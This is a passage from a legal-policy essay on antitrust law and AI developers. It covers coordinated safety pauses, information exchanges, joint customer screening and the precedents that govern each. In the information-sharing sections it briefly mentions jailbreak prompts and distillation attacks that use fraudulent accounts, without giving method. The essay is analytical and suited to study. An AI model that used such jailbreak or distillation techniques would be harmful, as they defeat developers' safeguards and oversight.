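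In *Bigelow v. RKO* (1946), the Supreme Court allowed juries to make a reasonable estimate of damages when the defendants' own violation had made precise proof impossible. But a plaintiff must first prove some loss. The subscribers sued six days after the essay. Even if the delay had begun at once, missing an improvement worth $4 a month would have cost each of them 80 cents by then.

The injunction is easier to justify because federal law allows one against threatened harm, so the subscribers don't have to wait until a model is late. They would still need to show that a real agreement threatens to delay a model. The developers will also argue that careful testing makes a model more valuable to customers, which would offset some of the loss. That may well be true, but it's a weak response to subscribers who would have preferred to choose between a fast developer and a careful one.

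### What the companies' files would have to show

The subscribers' strongest argument combines the public statements with the private work. Senior staff at several laboratories had said that competition kept them from slowing down alone. The head of one company then proposed common limits, the heads of three rivals endorsed the proposal within a day, and OpenAI confirmed that it was already working with two of the other companies and would not wait for an exemption. A judge could find an agreement plausible on those facts.

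The defendants can answer that the executives were debating public policy. The only specific promise was about evaluators, Amodei had linked the doubtful forms of coordination to government support, and OpenAI's pauses had other explanations. They would add that a court could not enforce an agreement with no speed limit or date, and that subscribers could not measure its effects. On the public evidence, the developers seem to have the better argument, especially about damages. The main reason for doubt is Lehane's several weeks of joint work.

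If the case survives a motion to dismiss, these records would matter most:

- **Release schedules** from before and after September 12, with the reason for each change. A model that moved from November to January because it failed a test helps the developers. One that moved because a rival had promised to wait helps the subscribers.
- **Notes and messages from the joint work**, especially any mention of release dates, computing capacity or how fast models should improve.
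- **Internal forecasts** of what a delay would cost, and whether they assumed that the other companies would delay too.
- **Records of OpenAI's pauses**, including who decided on them and whether any rival knew beforehand. If OpenAI had asked Anthropic or Google what they would do before it stopped training in September, the pause would look much less independent.

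## Whether safety can justify an agreement to slow or limit a product

If the *Buist* subscribers proved that four developers agreed to improve their models more slowly, the developers would answer that they did it to keep people safe. A judge may or may not consider that answer, depending on which rule applies.

### How a court picks the rule

Under the per se rule, the developers' reasons don't matter. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a 2022 appeals court ruling that weighing the claimed benefits of price fixing "would have been legal error". Courts usually treat agreements to limit output the same way, because holding back supply also raises prices.

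Rivals can sometimes escape the per se rule if their product could not exist without cooperation. *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979) concerned a license that let a television network use a large catalog of songs for one fee. The composers had literally agreed on a price. But no network could have bargained with every composer separately, so the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back for review under the rule of reason.

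The agreement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) is closer to a slowdown. The college association limited how many football games its members could show on television, and so limited output. The Court still used the rule of reason, because a sports league needs some common rules. But the association lost, because colleges could play football without the television limit.

The other exception is for **ancillary restraints**, limits that help a larger, legitimate deal work. In the classic example, an English case from 1711, the seller of a bakery promised not to compete with the buyer nearby for a limited time. Few people would pay much for a bakery if the seller could open another one next door. In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City* (1985), an appliance retailer and a home improvement retailer built stores side by side and promised not to sell each other's products. The appeals court applied the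 rule of reason because the promise helped them create something new together.

A simple test for this is to remove the limit and see what is left of the agreement. A bakery sale is still a sale without the seller's promise not to compete, but an agreement to stop training for six months consists only of the pause, so nothing is left.

A pause is more likely to be lawful if the developers are running a joint project that needs it. Suppose four of them fund a laboratory that checks whether new models help people make pathogens, and hospitals and banks rely on its certificate. A rule that nobody may advertise a model as certified until the laboratory has finished is clearly ancillary to that project. A rule that nobody may release a model until then is harder to defend, because a developer could sell the model without the certificate. A rule that nobody may train a larger model before 2028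 is not ancillary, because it has nothing to do with the laboratory.

The developers can also argue that a pause doesn't limit output, because they would keep selling their existing models, perhaps to more customers than before, and would delay only the improvements. Courts have little experience with agreements of that kind, which favors the rule of reason. But subscribers pay partly for the improvements, and they will argue that refusing to make a better product is as harmful as refusing to make more of the old one. A fixed, unconditional halt probably carries a serious risk of per se treatment. A pause that begins when a model fails a specific test is more likely to get the rule of reason.

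### Four ways to organize a pause

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme they called coordinated pausing. Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, and the other developers pause work on similar models. The developers resume work once they have adequate precautions. Alaga and Schuett described four versions, and Felstead assessed the antitrust risk of each.

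| Version | What the developers promise | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing; each decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract to pause when any member's model fails | Considerable; it may be illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, each promising to pause when the auditor reports a failure by anyone | Uncertain; there is an argument for the rule of reason |
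| Legal requirement | Nothing to one another; the law orders the pause | None for obeying the law |

Using a mutual auditor is legally riskier than it looks. The developers sign nothing with each other, but each knows that the others are signing the same contract, much as the film distributors in *Interstate Circuit* knew that all eight had received the same letter. An independent auditor with objective tests does, however, make it harder to argue that the developers are using the pause to protect their profits.

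The scheme would also cause many more pauses. If each of four developers independently has a 20% chance of failing a test in a given year, a developer that pauses only for its own failures has a 20% chance of pausing that year. If any developer's failure stops all four, that chance rises to 59%. Subscribers would call the additional pauses the harm, although the developers would defend them as the scheme's purpose.

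OpenAI's charter contains an older promise of this kind. It says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead points out that a company can decide by itself to stop competing, but that the other company would presumably have to agree to be assisted. Two rivals would then have an agreement under which one of them leaves the market.

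### The engineers who refused to compete on price

The most important precedent on safety is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Society's code of ethics forbade competitive bidding. A client had to choose an engineer by background and reputation before the two could discuss a fee. If they couldn't agree on one, the client could start again with another engineer. An engineer had to withdraw if a client insisted on comparing prices.

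The Society argued that the ban protected the public. Finding the most efficient design for a structure is difficult and expensive, so an engineer who won a job with a very low bid would be tempted to do less of that work. Clients who always chose the lowest bidder would get worse buildings, some of them dangerous.

This argument is sensible, but the trial judge never decided whether it was true, and the U.S. Supreme Court said there was no need to. Under the rule of reason, courts consider only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, so despite the rule's name, defendants cannot rely on just any reasonable argument.

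The Court also thought that the Society's defense proved the government's case. The ban could protect the public only by keeping fees higher than bidding would have, because engineers paid the lower fees would still have had a reason to skimp. The Sherman Act assumes that competition improves quality and safety as well as price, and an industry that considers itself an exception has to persuade Congress. The Court said that the law would hardly apply to anything if dangerous products were exempt, because cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all hurt people.

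The AI developers' argument is very similar. Engineers said that competition on price would make them skimp on design, and AI executives say that competition on speed will make them skimp on safety. Better documentation of the dangers wouldn't distinguish the developers' case, because the Court didn't consider documentation relevant. Nor would the risk to people who never bought the product, since a collapsing bridge also hurts such people and the opinion expressly mentions harm to "the public at large". The remaining difference is the scale of the danger, which is a very good reason for Congress to act but not one that the Court's test can take into account.

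The opinion leaves some room for safety measures:

- **Independent decisions** are lawful. An engineer may refuse to quote a price before understanding the job, and a customer may decide that quality matters more than cost.
- **Safety limits on marketing** can be lawful if they don't harm competition and reasonably serve the seller's aim of protecting the public or avoiding liability. The Court's example was a hair-care company that restricted its own distributor. This would help a developer that restricts its resellers more than it would help a group of rivals.
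- **Narrower rules** may survive. The Society could ask for permission to adopt a guideline aimed only at deceptively low bids.

Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, wanted to leave open whether courts could ever count benefits other than competition when judging a profession's rules. But Blackmun thought the engineers' ban was far too broad, because it applied even when a client had given every engineer complete information about the project. This matters to AI developers because even the two justices most open to the safety argument rejected a rule that restricted more than the danger required.

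The Society also pointed out that Congress had told federal agencies to choose engineers in much the same way as the Society's code did. The Court replied that one buyer's decision not to compare prices doesn't let sellers impose that decision on everyone else. Similarly, a government agency's decision to buy only models that had been through a long safety review would not entitle developers to withhold other models from everybody.

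### Dentists, lawyers and athletes

In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), a group of dentists agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers, which used them to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists said that X-rays alone were misleading and that insurers would refuse to pay for care that patients needed. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them. Like the engineers, the dentists were arguing that customers with more information would make dangerous choices, and they had no good evidence that this was happening. AI developers would face the same objection if they jointly refused to show business customers their safety test results on the ground that customers would misread them.

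Lawyers in Washington, D.C., had an even more sympathetic cause. In 1983, most of the hundred or so who regularly defended poor clients there stopped taking new cases until the city paid them more. Low pay was probably hurting their clients, and the city soon raised it. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court still held that the boycott was illegal per se.

In *Alston*, a more recent case, the college association asked for lenient treatment because it served education and amateur sport. The Court refused, as it had refused the engineers and the lawyers. Some of the association's limits survived because fans might want amateur sport, not because amateurism was a social goal. Developers should likewise present safety as a feature that customers want.

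*United States v. Brown University* (1993) is the best precedent for counting social benefits directly. MIT and the Ivy League universities had agreed on how much financial aid to offer students admitted by more than one of them. They said this left more money for poorer applicants. An appeals court told the trial judge to consider that benefit under a full rule-of-reason analysis, and the case then settled. The decision doesn't bind courts in California, and it relied partly on the universities' charitable character. *Alston* also makes it harder to extend to companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

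### Carmakers that held back cleaner technology

Two cases about car pollution come closest to an agreement to hold technology back. In the first, the Justice Department accused General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association of "hindering and delaying" antipollution devices since 1953. One of the devices, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, sent unburned gasoline back into the engine and cost the buyer $5 to $10. The carmakers made it standard starting with the 1963 models, but the government thought they could have done so earlier.

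The carmakers settled in 1969 without admitting anything. The settlement barred them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from presenting joint positions to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). In 1976 an appeals court dismissed related suits by 22 states and others (Environmental Law Reporter, *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, 1976). No court ruled that the alleged delay was illegal, so the case is a weak precedent.

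It is more useful as a guide to what enforcers object to. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), a revised version of the settlement, barred the companies from agreeing to delay pollution devices or to restrict one another's decisions about when to install them. It allowed otherwise lawful joint research but required the companies to send the Justice Department any agreement with another manufacturer to limit publicity about their research. The judgment was due to expire after five years.

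The carmakers said that their cooperation helped to reduce pollution, and that separate efforts would have met more frustration and failure. A federal judge in a related case was skeptical, remarking that their conduct "occasionally bordered on the leger-demain" (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (1973)). Companies that want to delay a safety improvement have a strong incentive to describe the delay as cooperation, so AI developers should expect judges to be suspicious.

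The second case ended with a finding of guilt. Diesel cars can clean their exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. From June 2009 to October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and how far a car could go between refills. A small tank limits how much exhaust a car can clean before it needs more fluid. According to a European Commission statement quoted by DieselNet, the companies "removed the uncertainty" about whether any of them would clean exhaust better than the law required.

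The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen about €875 million in 2021. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021). This was the first time the Commission had fined companies solely for restricting technical development.

On the same day, the Commission's competition department wrote to the carmakers about forms of cooperation that it saw no reason to pursue. The letter, European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), may be more useful to AI developers than the fine:

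- The carmakers had agreed on a standard filler neck, so that any bottle or pump would fit any car.
- They had set minimum quality requirements for parts, and each company could demand more.
- They had developed dosing software together, but each company adapted it to its own cars.
- They had focused their joint work on one technology and remained free to develop others.
- They had discussed how many refill stations drivers would need, which was acceptable as long as they shared only anonymized totals.

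A common format for safety reports is like the filler neck, and a list of minimum tests is like the quality requirements. An agreement that every company will run exactly twenty tests would be like the tank sizes, because it would stop companies from competing to be safer.

### How much it matters that AI developers propose the reverse

Unlike the carmakers, who were limiting a technology that protected the public, the AI developers want to limit a dangerous one. This important moral difference would also matter in practice. An enforcer has less reason to pursue companies trying to prevent a disaster. A judge may be slower to call their purpose obviously anticompetitive, which helps the developers avoid the per se rule.

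The legal difference is smaller. The developers would be setting a minimum level of caution, which sounds like the parts requirements that the Commission accepted, but the same agreement would limit how capable a model can be, and capability is most of what customers pay for. In both situations, each company also learns that its rivals won't surprise it with a better product next year, so it has less reason to hurry.

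The Commission's letter suggests one way to reduce the problem. The carmakers' agreements that the Commission found acceptable left each company free to do better. A joint rule requiring developers to fix a specific danger before release, by any method and as fast as they can, leaves them competing to fix it first. A rule barring any release before June removes that competition, because even a company that solves the problem in March must wait.

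### The coal case against the asset managers

Another case tests whether a shared concern for the climate can excuse an alleged agreement. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three of the largest investment managers. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* (2024), the states allege that the three used their shares in competing coal companies to press all of those companies to cut production, which raised prices. Part of their evidence is that the three investment managers joined climate initiatives whose members promised to use their shareholdings to reduce emissions.

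In August 2025 a federal judge in Texas allowed most of the case to continue. Two parts of the ruling should worry AI developers. The managers had joined a climate initiative at about the same time, and the judge treated this as parallel conduct. The judge also listed their "shared moral imperative to combat climate change" among the plus factors that suggested an agreement. Plaintiffs normally look for a shared financial motive, but here a shared moral motive served the same purpose, and AI executives have often spoken about their own moral motives.

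The ruling concerned only whether the allegations were sufficient, and ESG Today reports that the judge noted the lack of direct evidence and called the circumstantial case "a close call". The managers own shares in the coal companies but don't mine coal themselves, so the case doesn't show how a court would treat an agreement among producers.

Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to withdraw from the Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor group, and to stay out of organizations that require climate commitments from their members. A similar settlement with an AI developer could require it to leave an industry safety body and give up even the lawful parts of that body's work.

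BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the case. In March 2026 they asked the judge to remove some of the claims, arguing that those based on electricity buyers were too remote from coal, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*. The states opposed the request in April. In early September the Climate Litigation Database listed no ruling on it.

### A joint pause under the rule of reason

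Suppose the developers write a fairly careful agreement that avoids the per se rule. An independent laboratory tests each new model. If a model gives novices serious help in making a pathogen, its developer must fix the problem before releasing it. The other developers hold back models of similar ability for up to two months while they check them.

**Harm and the market.** To show that the developers have market power, the subscribers would normally have to define a market. Economists ask whether a single company that controlled all the frontier models could profitably raise prices by about 5%. If each dollar of sales leaves 60 cents after the cost of serving the customer, the increase is profitable only if the company loses less than about 7.7% of its sales. If it would lose more than that to cheaper, slightly weaker models, those models belong in the market too, and the developers' share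 shrinks.

The subscribers may avoid much of this argument. In *American Express*, the Supreme Court noted that plaintiffs challenging an agreement between competitors don't always have to define the market precisely. In the dentists' case, it was enough that insurers had asked for X-rays and couldn't get them. Subscribers could point to a finished model that passed its own tests but went unreleased for two months because a rival's model had failed.

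To justify the agreement, the developers need to show a benefit to competition that customers would recognize. Their best argument is that the agreement builds trust. Most buyers can't judge whether a model is safe, and a disaster involving one developer's model would frighten customers away from all of them. No company can solve these problems by being careful alone, which is why the developers need an agreement. If a hospital that had refused to use AI signs up because of the laboratory's safety certificate, the agreement has enlarged the market.

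This defense works only if the developers can prove it. Useful evidence would include customer contracts that asked for the certificate, or sales that rose after the laboratory opened. The developers can defend the agreement by arguing that it gives customers better information and leads them to buy more, but not by repeating the engineers' argument that customers would make unsafe choices if allowed to. The two arguments can sound similar in a press release, so the developers should choose their wording carefully.

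I doubt a court would accept the cleverer argument that preventing a catastrophe large enough to destroy the market must be good for competition. The logic is hard to fault, but any industry with a dangerous product could make a similar argument.

A less restrictive agreement might give customers the same assurance with less delay. If the laboratory can check a similar model in two weeks, the two-month limit is too long. The second developer's pause is the hardest part to defend because its model hasn't failed any test. The developers would have to explain why the laboratory can't test that model next.

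**Weighing harm against benefit.** If the subscribers fail to show a less restrictive alternative, many courts end the analysis. But the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the judge in *Buist*, held in *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023) that the trial judge must then weigh the harm against the benefits. Suppose the pause costs ordinary subscribers $80 million and the certificate is worth $120 million to new business customers. The benefit exceeds the harm, which favors the developers, but a judge may hesitate to make one group of customers pay for a benefit to another, especially if the groups are in different markets.

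The developers have a realistic chance of defending an agreement like this one, and a better chance if they drop the second developer's automatic pause. They would probably lose if they agreed to a general slowdown, because they would have to show a benefit to competition, and the concern that AI is moving too fast doesn't give anyone a reason to buy more of it.

### Why Europe might give a different answer

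European law formally leaves more room for such agreements. Article 101(1) of the EU treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition, but Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that improves products or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition. The companies must prove that their agreement meets all four conditions.

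In 2015 supermarkets and chicken producers in the Netherlands planned to stop selling the cheapest chicken for the sake of animal welfare and the environment. The Dutch competition authority concluded that the plan didn't meet the test, because shoppers would pay only about €0.82 a kilogram for improvements that would cost them about €1.46. A similar survey about AI might go better for the developers, but it would have to measure what their customers would pay, so it would miss much of the benefit of preventing a disaster, which goes to everyone else.

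Britain has gone furthest in counting benefits to people who don't buy the product. Since 2023, its competition authority's guidance has let companies defending an agreement to fight climate change count the benefits to all British consumers. The guidance doesn't cover AI safety, though it's reasonable to ask whether it should.

### What scholars and practitioners think

Well before anyone proposed a slowdown, Miles Brundage and colleagues argued in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) that AI companies could lawfully work together with the right antitrust procedures in place. They also warned against using a good goal as cover for practices that hurt consumers.

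Hua and Belfield (2021) take the most optimistic position. In *AI & Antitrust*, they examined fourteen forms of cooperation, mainly under EU law, and concluded that companies could avoid serious legal problems by structuring the cooperation carefully, either keeping it outside Article 101(1) or using the exemption. They also observed that companies compete on how responsibly they develop AI. That supports the trust argument, but it also means that an agreement making companies equally safe can reduce competition, as happened with the diesel cars.

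Felstead, who writes about American law, is more worried. He thinks companies may avoid useful cooperation because they fear lawsuits, even ones they would win, and he wants legal changes to protect that cooperation. His analysis also suggests that a contract to pause remains risky even if it is carefully drafted and has a good purpose.

In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* published antitrust experts' answers to whether agreements to slow the rollout of AI need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, and warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another said that the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety against competition at all,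 and that accepting safety as a justification would invite many others.

Both are probably right, but about different agreements. The rule of reason can handle joint testing, because the developers can show that customers value it. It offers little defense for a long slowdown, whose main benefit is preventing terrible harm to the public. Guidance wouldn't solve that problem either, because it doesn't bind a judge or a subscriber suing for treble damages.

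## Sharing information and vetting customers together

Developers that give up on a joint slowdown might still want to warn one another when a model does something dangerous. A warning doesn't limit anyone's output, so it avoids the main problem with a pause. But a standing arrangement to exchange information is an agreement under Section 1, and courts have found some exchanges illegal even though the companies never agreed on a price.

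Suppose a hospital asks two developers for bids. One plans to bid $4 million and doesn't know that its rival has bid $5 million. If it learns of that bid, it can raise its own to $4.9 million and still win. The hospital then pays $900,000 more, although neither developer promised the other anything about price.

### How an exchange can break the law by itself

In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), 18 makers of cardboard boxes told one another, on request, what they had last charged or quoted particular customers. Together they made about 90% of the shipments from plants in the southeastern United States. They had not agreed to charge the same prices, prices were falling, and new plants kept opening. The Supreme Court still ruled against them, because a seller who learned a rival's price usually matched it, which kept prices closer together than they would otherwise have been.

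In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), eight companies that made about 94% of wallboard sales phoned one another to check the prices that customers said rivals had offered. They argued that they had to check to obey a law against price discrimination, which lets a seller match a rival's lower offer. The Court rejected that excuse but said that exchanging prices isn't always harmful and can even make a market more competitive. Judges should look mainly at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information, and current prices are the most dangerous kind. The Court also held that a criminal conviction requires proof of intent, which should reassure researchers who exchange safety findings in good faith.

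In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an Exxon employee alleged that 14 oil and petrochemical companies, with 80 to 90% of the industry's professional workforce, had exchanged salary data. A federal appeals court in New York revived the suit. The data covered current pay and future budgets, and the companies met to discuss them. A consultant combined the figures, but some reports covered as few as three companies. Employees couldn't see the results, so they couldn't use them to ask for a raise.

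Together, the cases give a company's lawyer a fairly clear set of questions. Are the data recent, or do they describe plans? Can a reader tell which company or customer they describe? Can customers see them too? How few sellers are there? The small number of frontier developers counts against them, so they need good answers to the other questions.

In 1996 guidance for the health care industry, the Justice Department and the FTC said they would normally not challenge a survey if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed, and none supplied more than 25% of any figure. Lawyers also used these conditions as a rule of thumb in other industries until the agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023. Four frontier developers could not have met the five-company minimum, and neither could the three big memory makers.

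European law is stricter about the information exchange itself. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which Portuguese banks had shared their planned loan margins and individual lending volumes for more than a decade. The Court held that authorities can treat such an exchange as a restriction of competition by its nature, without measuring its effect on borrowers. A developer that shares plans with European rivals therefore can't rely on arguing that prices didn't rise.

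### What developers might tell one another

A fact that is harmless in a security engineer's hands can be valuable to a sales director. The table lists the main kinds of information from safer to riskier.

| Information | What a rival could learn | A safer way to handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards | Little about business plans | Send it quickly to security staff, with any known fix |
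| Incidents | Perhaps which customer was involved | Remove customer names and contract terms |
| Dangerous-capability findings | How strong an unreleased model is | Describe the danger and the test, without the model's name or schedule |
| Test results | How the products compare | Share the test itself, and publish scores for models already on sale |
| Release dates | Whether it needs to hurry | Tell an evaluator or a government agency, not a rival |
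| Training budgets and compute purchases | How large the next model will be, and roughly when it will arrive | Let an auditor confirm only whether a stated limit was met |
| Prices and customer terms | What to bid | Do not share them |

The hardest decision is whether to share findings about dangerous capabilities. The message "Our next model, due in March, can help a novice make a pathogen" includes a warning that rivals may urgently need, but also whose model it is and when it is due, which they shouldn't know. Removing the name and date helps, but with so few developers the others can probably guess whose model it is. Even so, the risk of sending the warning seems acceptable if the recipients work on safeguards and the message doesn't mention the sender's plans.

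A 2025 test exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, which Felstead cites as an example of joint safety testing, avoided most of this difficulty. Each company ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published the results, so customers could read them too.

### The cybersecurity precedents

Companies faced a similar problem when they wanted to warn one another about hackers. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that they didn't think antitrust "is – or should be – a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that threat information is usually technical, such as the signature of a malicious program, and that a rival can learn very little from it about prices or output.

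The statement didn't bind private plaintiffs or states. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts certain exchanges from the antitrust laws. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the exemption covers cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. The act doesn't permit price fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, customer lists, or future competitive plans.

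The exemption was in force in early December 2026, but only until December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). It first expired on September 30, 2025. The president signed a renewal on February 3, 2026, which *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes as retroactive, and a later stopgap extended the exemption to December 11. Industry groups want protection until 2035, but Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Senator Rand Paul would not accept a long renewal without a provision on speech.

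When the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapses, companies may still share threat information, but they lose their statutory protection. Morrison Foerster warned in *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* that this raises the risk most for sharing between private companies. The possibility of retroactive renewal offers little reassurance, because a lawyer deciding whether to send a warning can't know that Congress will later protect it.

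The act would help AI developers with only part of their problem. It should cover stolen passwords or an attack on a developer's servers, but a finding that a model can help design a pathogen is not a cyber threat indicator. The act also excludes conduct that merely breaks consumer terms of service, which matters when the suspicious activity is someone using a chatbot too much.

### How the Frontier Model Forum shares information

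Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. The six members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), members may share vulnerabilities, threats such as attempts to break into a model, and "capabilities of concern", including help with weapons or hacking.

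The agreement also limits recipients to nine uses of the information, such as improving safeguards, testing models and planning for incidents. Most of the descriptions restrict the use to safety or security. Prices, release dates and computing budgets don't appear among the categories. This is close to the approach that *Gypsum* and *Todd* support.

The Frontier Model Forum says its legal and technical systems ensure antitrust compliance, but outsiders can't check this because few details about its information exchange are public. Its *Progress Update* (February 2026) said that members had shared collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safeguards) and improved safety protocols, and that the Forum planned to include other frontier developers next. SpaceXAI, one of the four companies in the slowdown suit, was still not a member in August, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty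 and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), so it was outside the main channel for safety information.

Limits on how members may use shared information are hard to enforce. A researcher who learns that a rival's unreleased model is unusually good at hacking can promise to use that knowledge only for safeguards, but will still know it when a manager asks whether to release their own model early. The members would do better to send such findings to people who have no say over release dates.

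### Cooperation against model copying

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do it with their own models, but a rival can also use it to copy abilities it didn't pay to develop. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, few enough that a single account might not look strange.

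This is a good case for sharing because one network could open accounts at several developers and look harmless to each. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the three companies were using the Forum to help one another detect such copying. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, later testified that members had taken a "fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify copying. They had not discussed how to counter it.

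The line between identifying and countering makes legal sense. If one developer tells the others that certain accounts share a payment card and send near-identical prompts, each can check that fact and act on it as it likes, whereas an agreement to block a company is a joint refusal to sell. *Cement Manufacturers v. United States* (1925) is a helpful precedent for sharing such facts. Some builders ordered more cement than a job needed under fixed-price contracts, so that they could profit when the price rose. The cement makers shared details of the contracts to catch them, and also circulated lists of customers who were behind on their bills. The Supreme Court found nothing illegal, since the makers had not agreed how to treat anyone on the lists.

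The unhelpful precedent for developers is *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941). Dress designers jointly refused to sell to shops that stocked cheap copies of their designs, and the Court said that even illegal copying would not have justified the boycott. Courts have become more flexible about boycotts since then, and a national security threat is more serious than a copied dress, but developers that jointly cut off a suspected copier would still have to explain why they couldn't do it separately.

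Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) to settle such questions. The bill would protect good-faith sharing about listed AI security risks, including distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Companies would have to prove that their purpose was safety and that at most "an insubstantial part" of the action served any other purpose. They would also need internal controls on how they used the information.

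The bill's sharing clause doesn't permit boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. Unlike the 2015 act, it doesn't expressly exclude customer lists or future competitive plans, perhaps because developers need to share the names of suspicious customers. Sharing those names would help against copying, but the lack of an exclusion could also let developers share a release schedule along with a safety warning. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) records only the bill's introduction, on July 23.

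Developers also lack agency guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024 without replacing them. They were still writing new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market policy group, had asked the agencies to cover AI safety in the new guidelines. In September, Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Developers should probably take that as an invitation to describe their plans to the agencies, but not as permission to carry them out.

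### When suppliers screen buyers together

Chip, memory and cloud companies can sometimes stop a dangerous project before any model exists, because training one takes a lot of hardware. They might want to ask buyers the same questions or refuse the same buyers.

The main legal risk of a shared questionnaire is that it can be used as evidence of collusion. In the memory suit, Judge Wise counted the makers' allegedly near-identical questions against them. Suppliers that want a common form should therefore develop it openly and publish who wrote it and why. Banks already do something similar. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, publishes a questionnaire that banks use to check other banks for money-laundering risk, and each bank decides for itself whether to do business with them.

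A shared refusal list raises the second problem, a **group boycott**, in which companies agree not to deal with someone. The main modern case is *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About 100 office-supply retailers owned a wholesale cooperative, which expelled one of them without a hearing or an explanation. The Supreme Court said the per se rule would apply only if the expelled retailer showed that the cooperative had market power or exclusive control over something competitors needed. The retailer could still buy from the cooperative and lost only its share of the profits.

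If Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron shared a list of customers to refuse, a startup on it would have almost nobody else to buy DRAM from. The suppliers would then have a weak argument that they lack market power.

The developers would have a better argument based on purpose. In the dentists' case, the Supreme Court said that the per se rule for boycotts generally applies when powerful firms cut off customers or suppliers to stop them from dealing with a competitor. Refusing a buyer who might build a weapon has a different purpose, so a court would probably use the rule of reason. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell cloud computing and also develop AI models. If they jointly refused a young AI company because its safety record looked poor, they would be cutting off a competitor.

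A similar worry came up over Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected companies early access to its Mythos model so they could improve their security. An article in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, argued that the arrangement risked looking like a joint refusal to deal with outsiders. The risk seems modest if Anthropic alone chose the partners, since a company can normally pick its own customers. It would be much greater if the partners could vote on whether to admit their competitors.

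### A safer way to screen buyers

Suppose a cloud provider receives a large order from an unfamiliar company. It first checks the government's lists. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organizations that need a license to receive certain American technology, and a supplier doesn't need its rivals' agreement to comply. Next, the provider asks an independent screening firm who owns the customer. The firm reports that the registered address is a mail drop and that the owner also runs a sanctioned business, but it makes no recommendation. The provider then applies its already published criteria, makes its own decision, records the reasons and lets the customer appeal.

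Another provider might read the same report and accept the order. That is the drawback of deciding separately, and its size can be calculated. Assume that each of four providers catches 90% of dangerous buyers and wrongly refuses 1% of honest ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Method | Dangerous buyers who find a seller | Honest buyers whom all four refuse, out of a million |
|---|---|---|
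| One shared refusal list | 10% | 10,000 |
| Separate decisions | 34% | Almost none |
| Separate decisions with better shared facts (97% caught) | 11% | Almost none |

The real gap between the methods is smaller than this because providers' mistakes are not independent. The same odd address will worry all of them. Still, the last row shows why sharing facts is useful. If shared facts make each provider's own check good enough, separate decisions work almost as well as a common list, and an honest buyer wrongly refused by one provider can still go to another.

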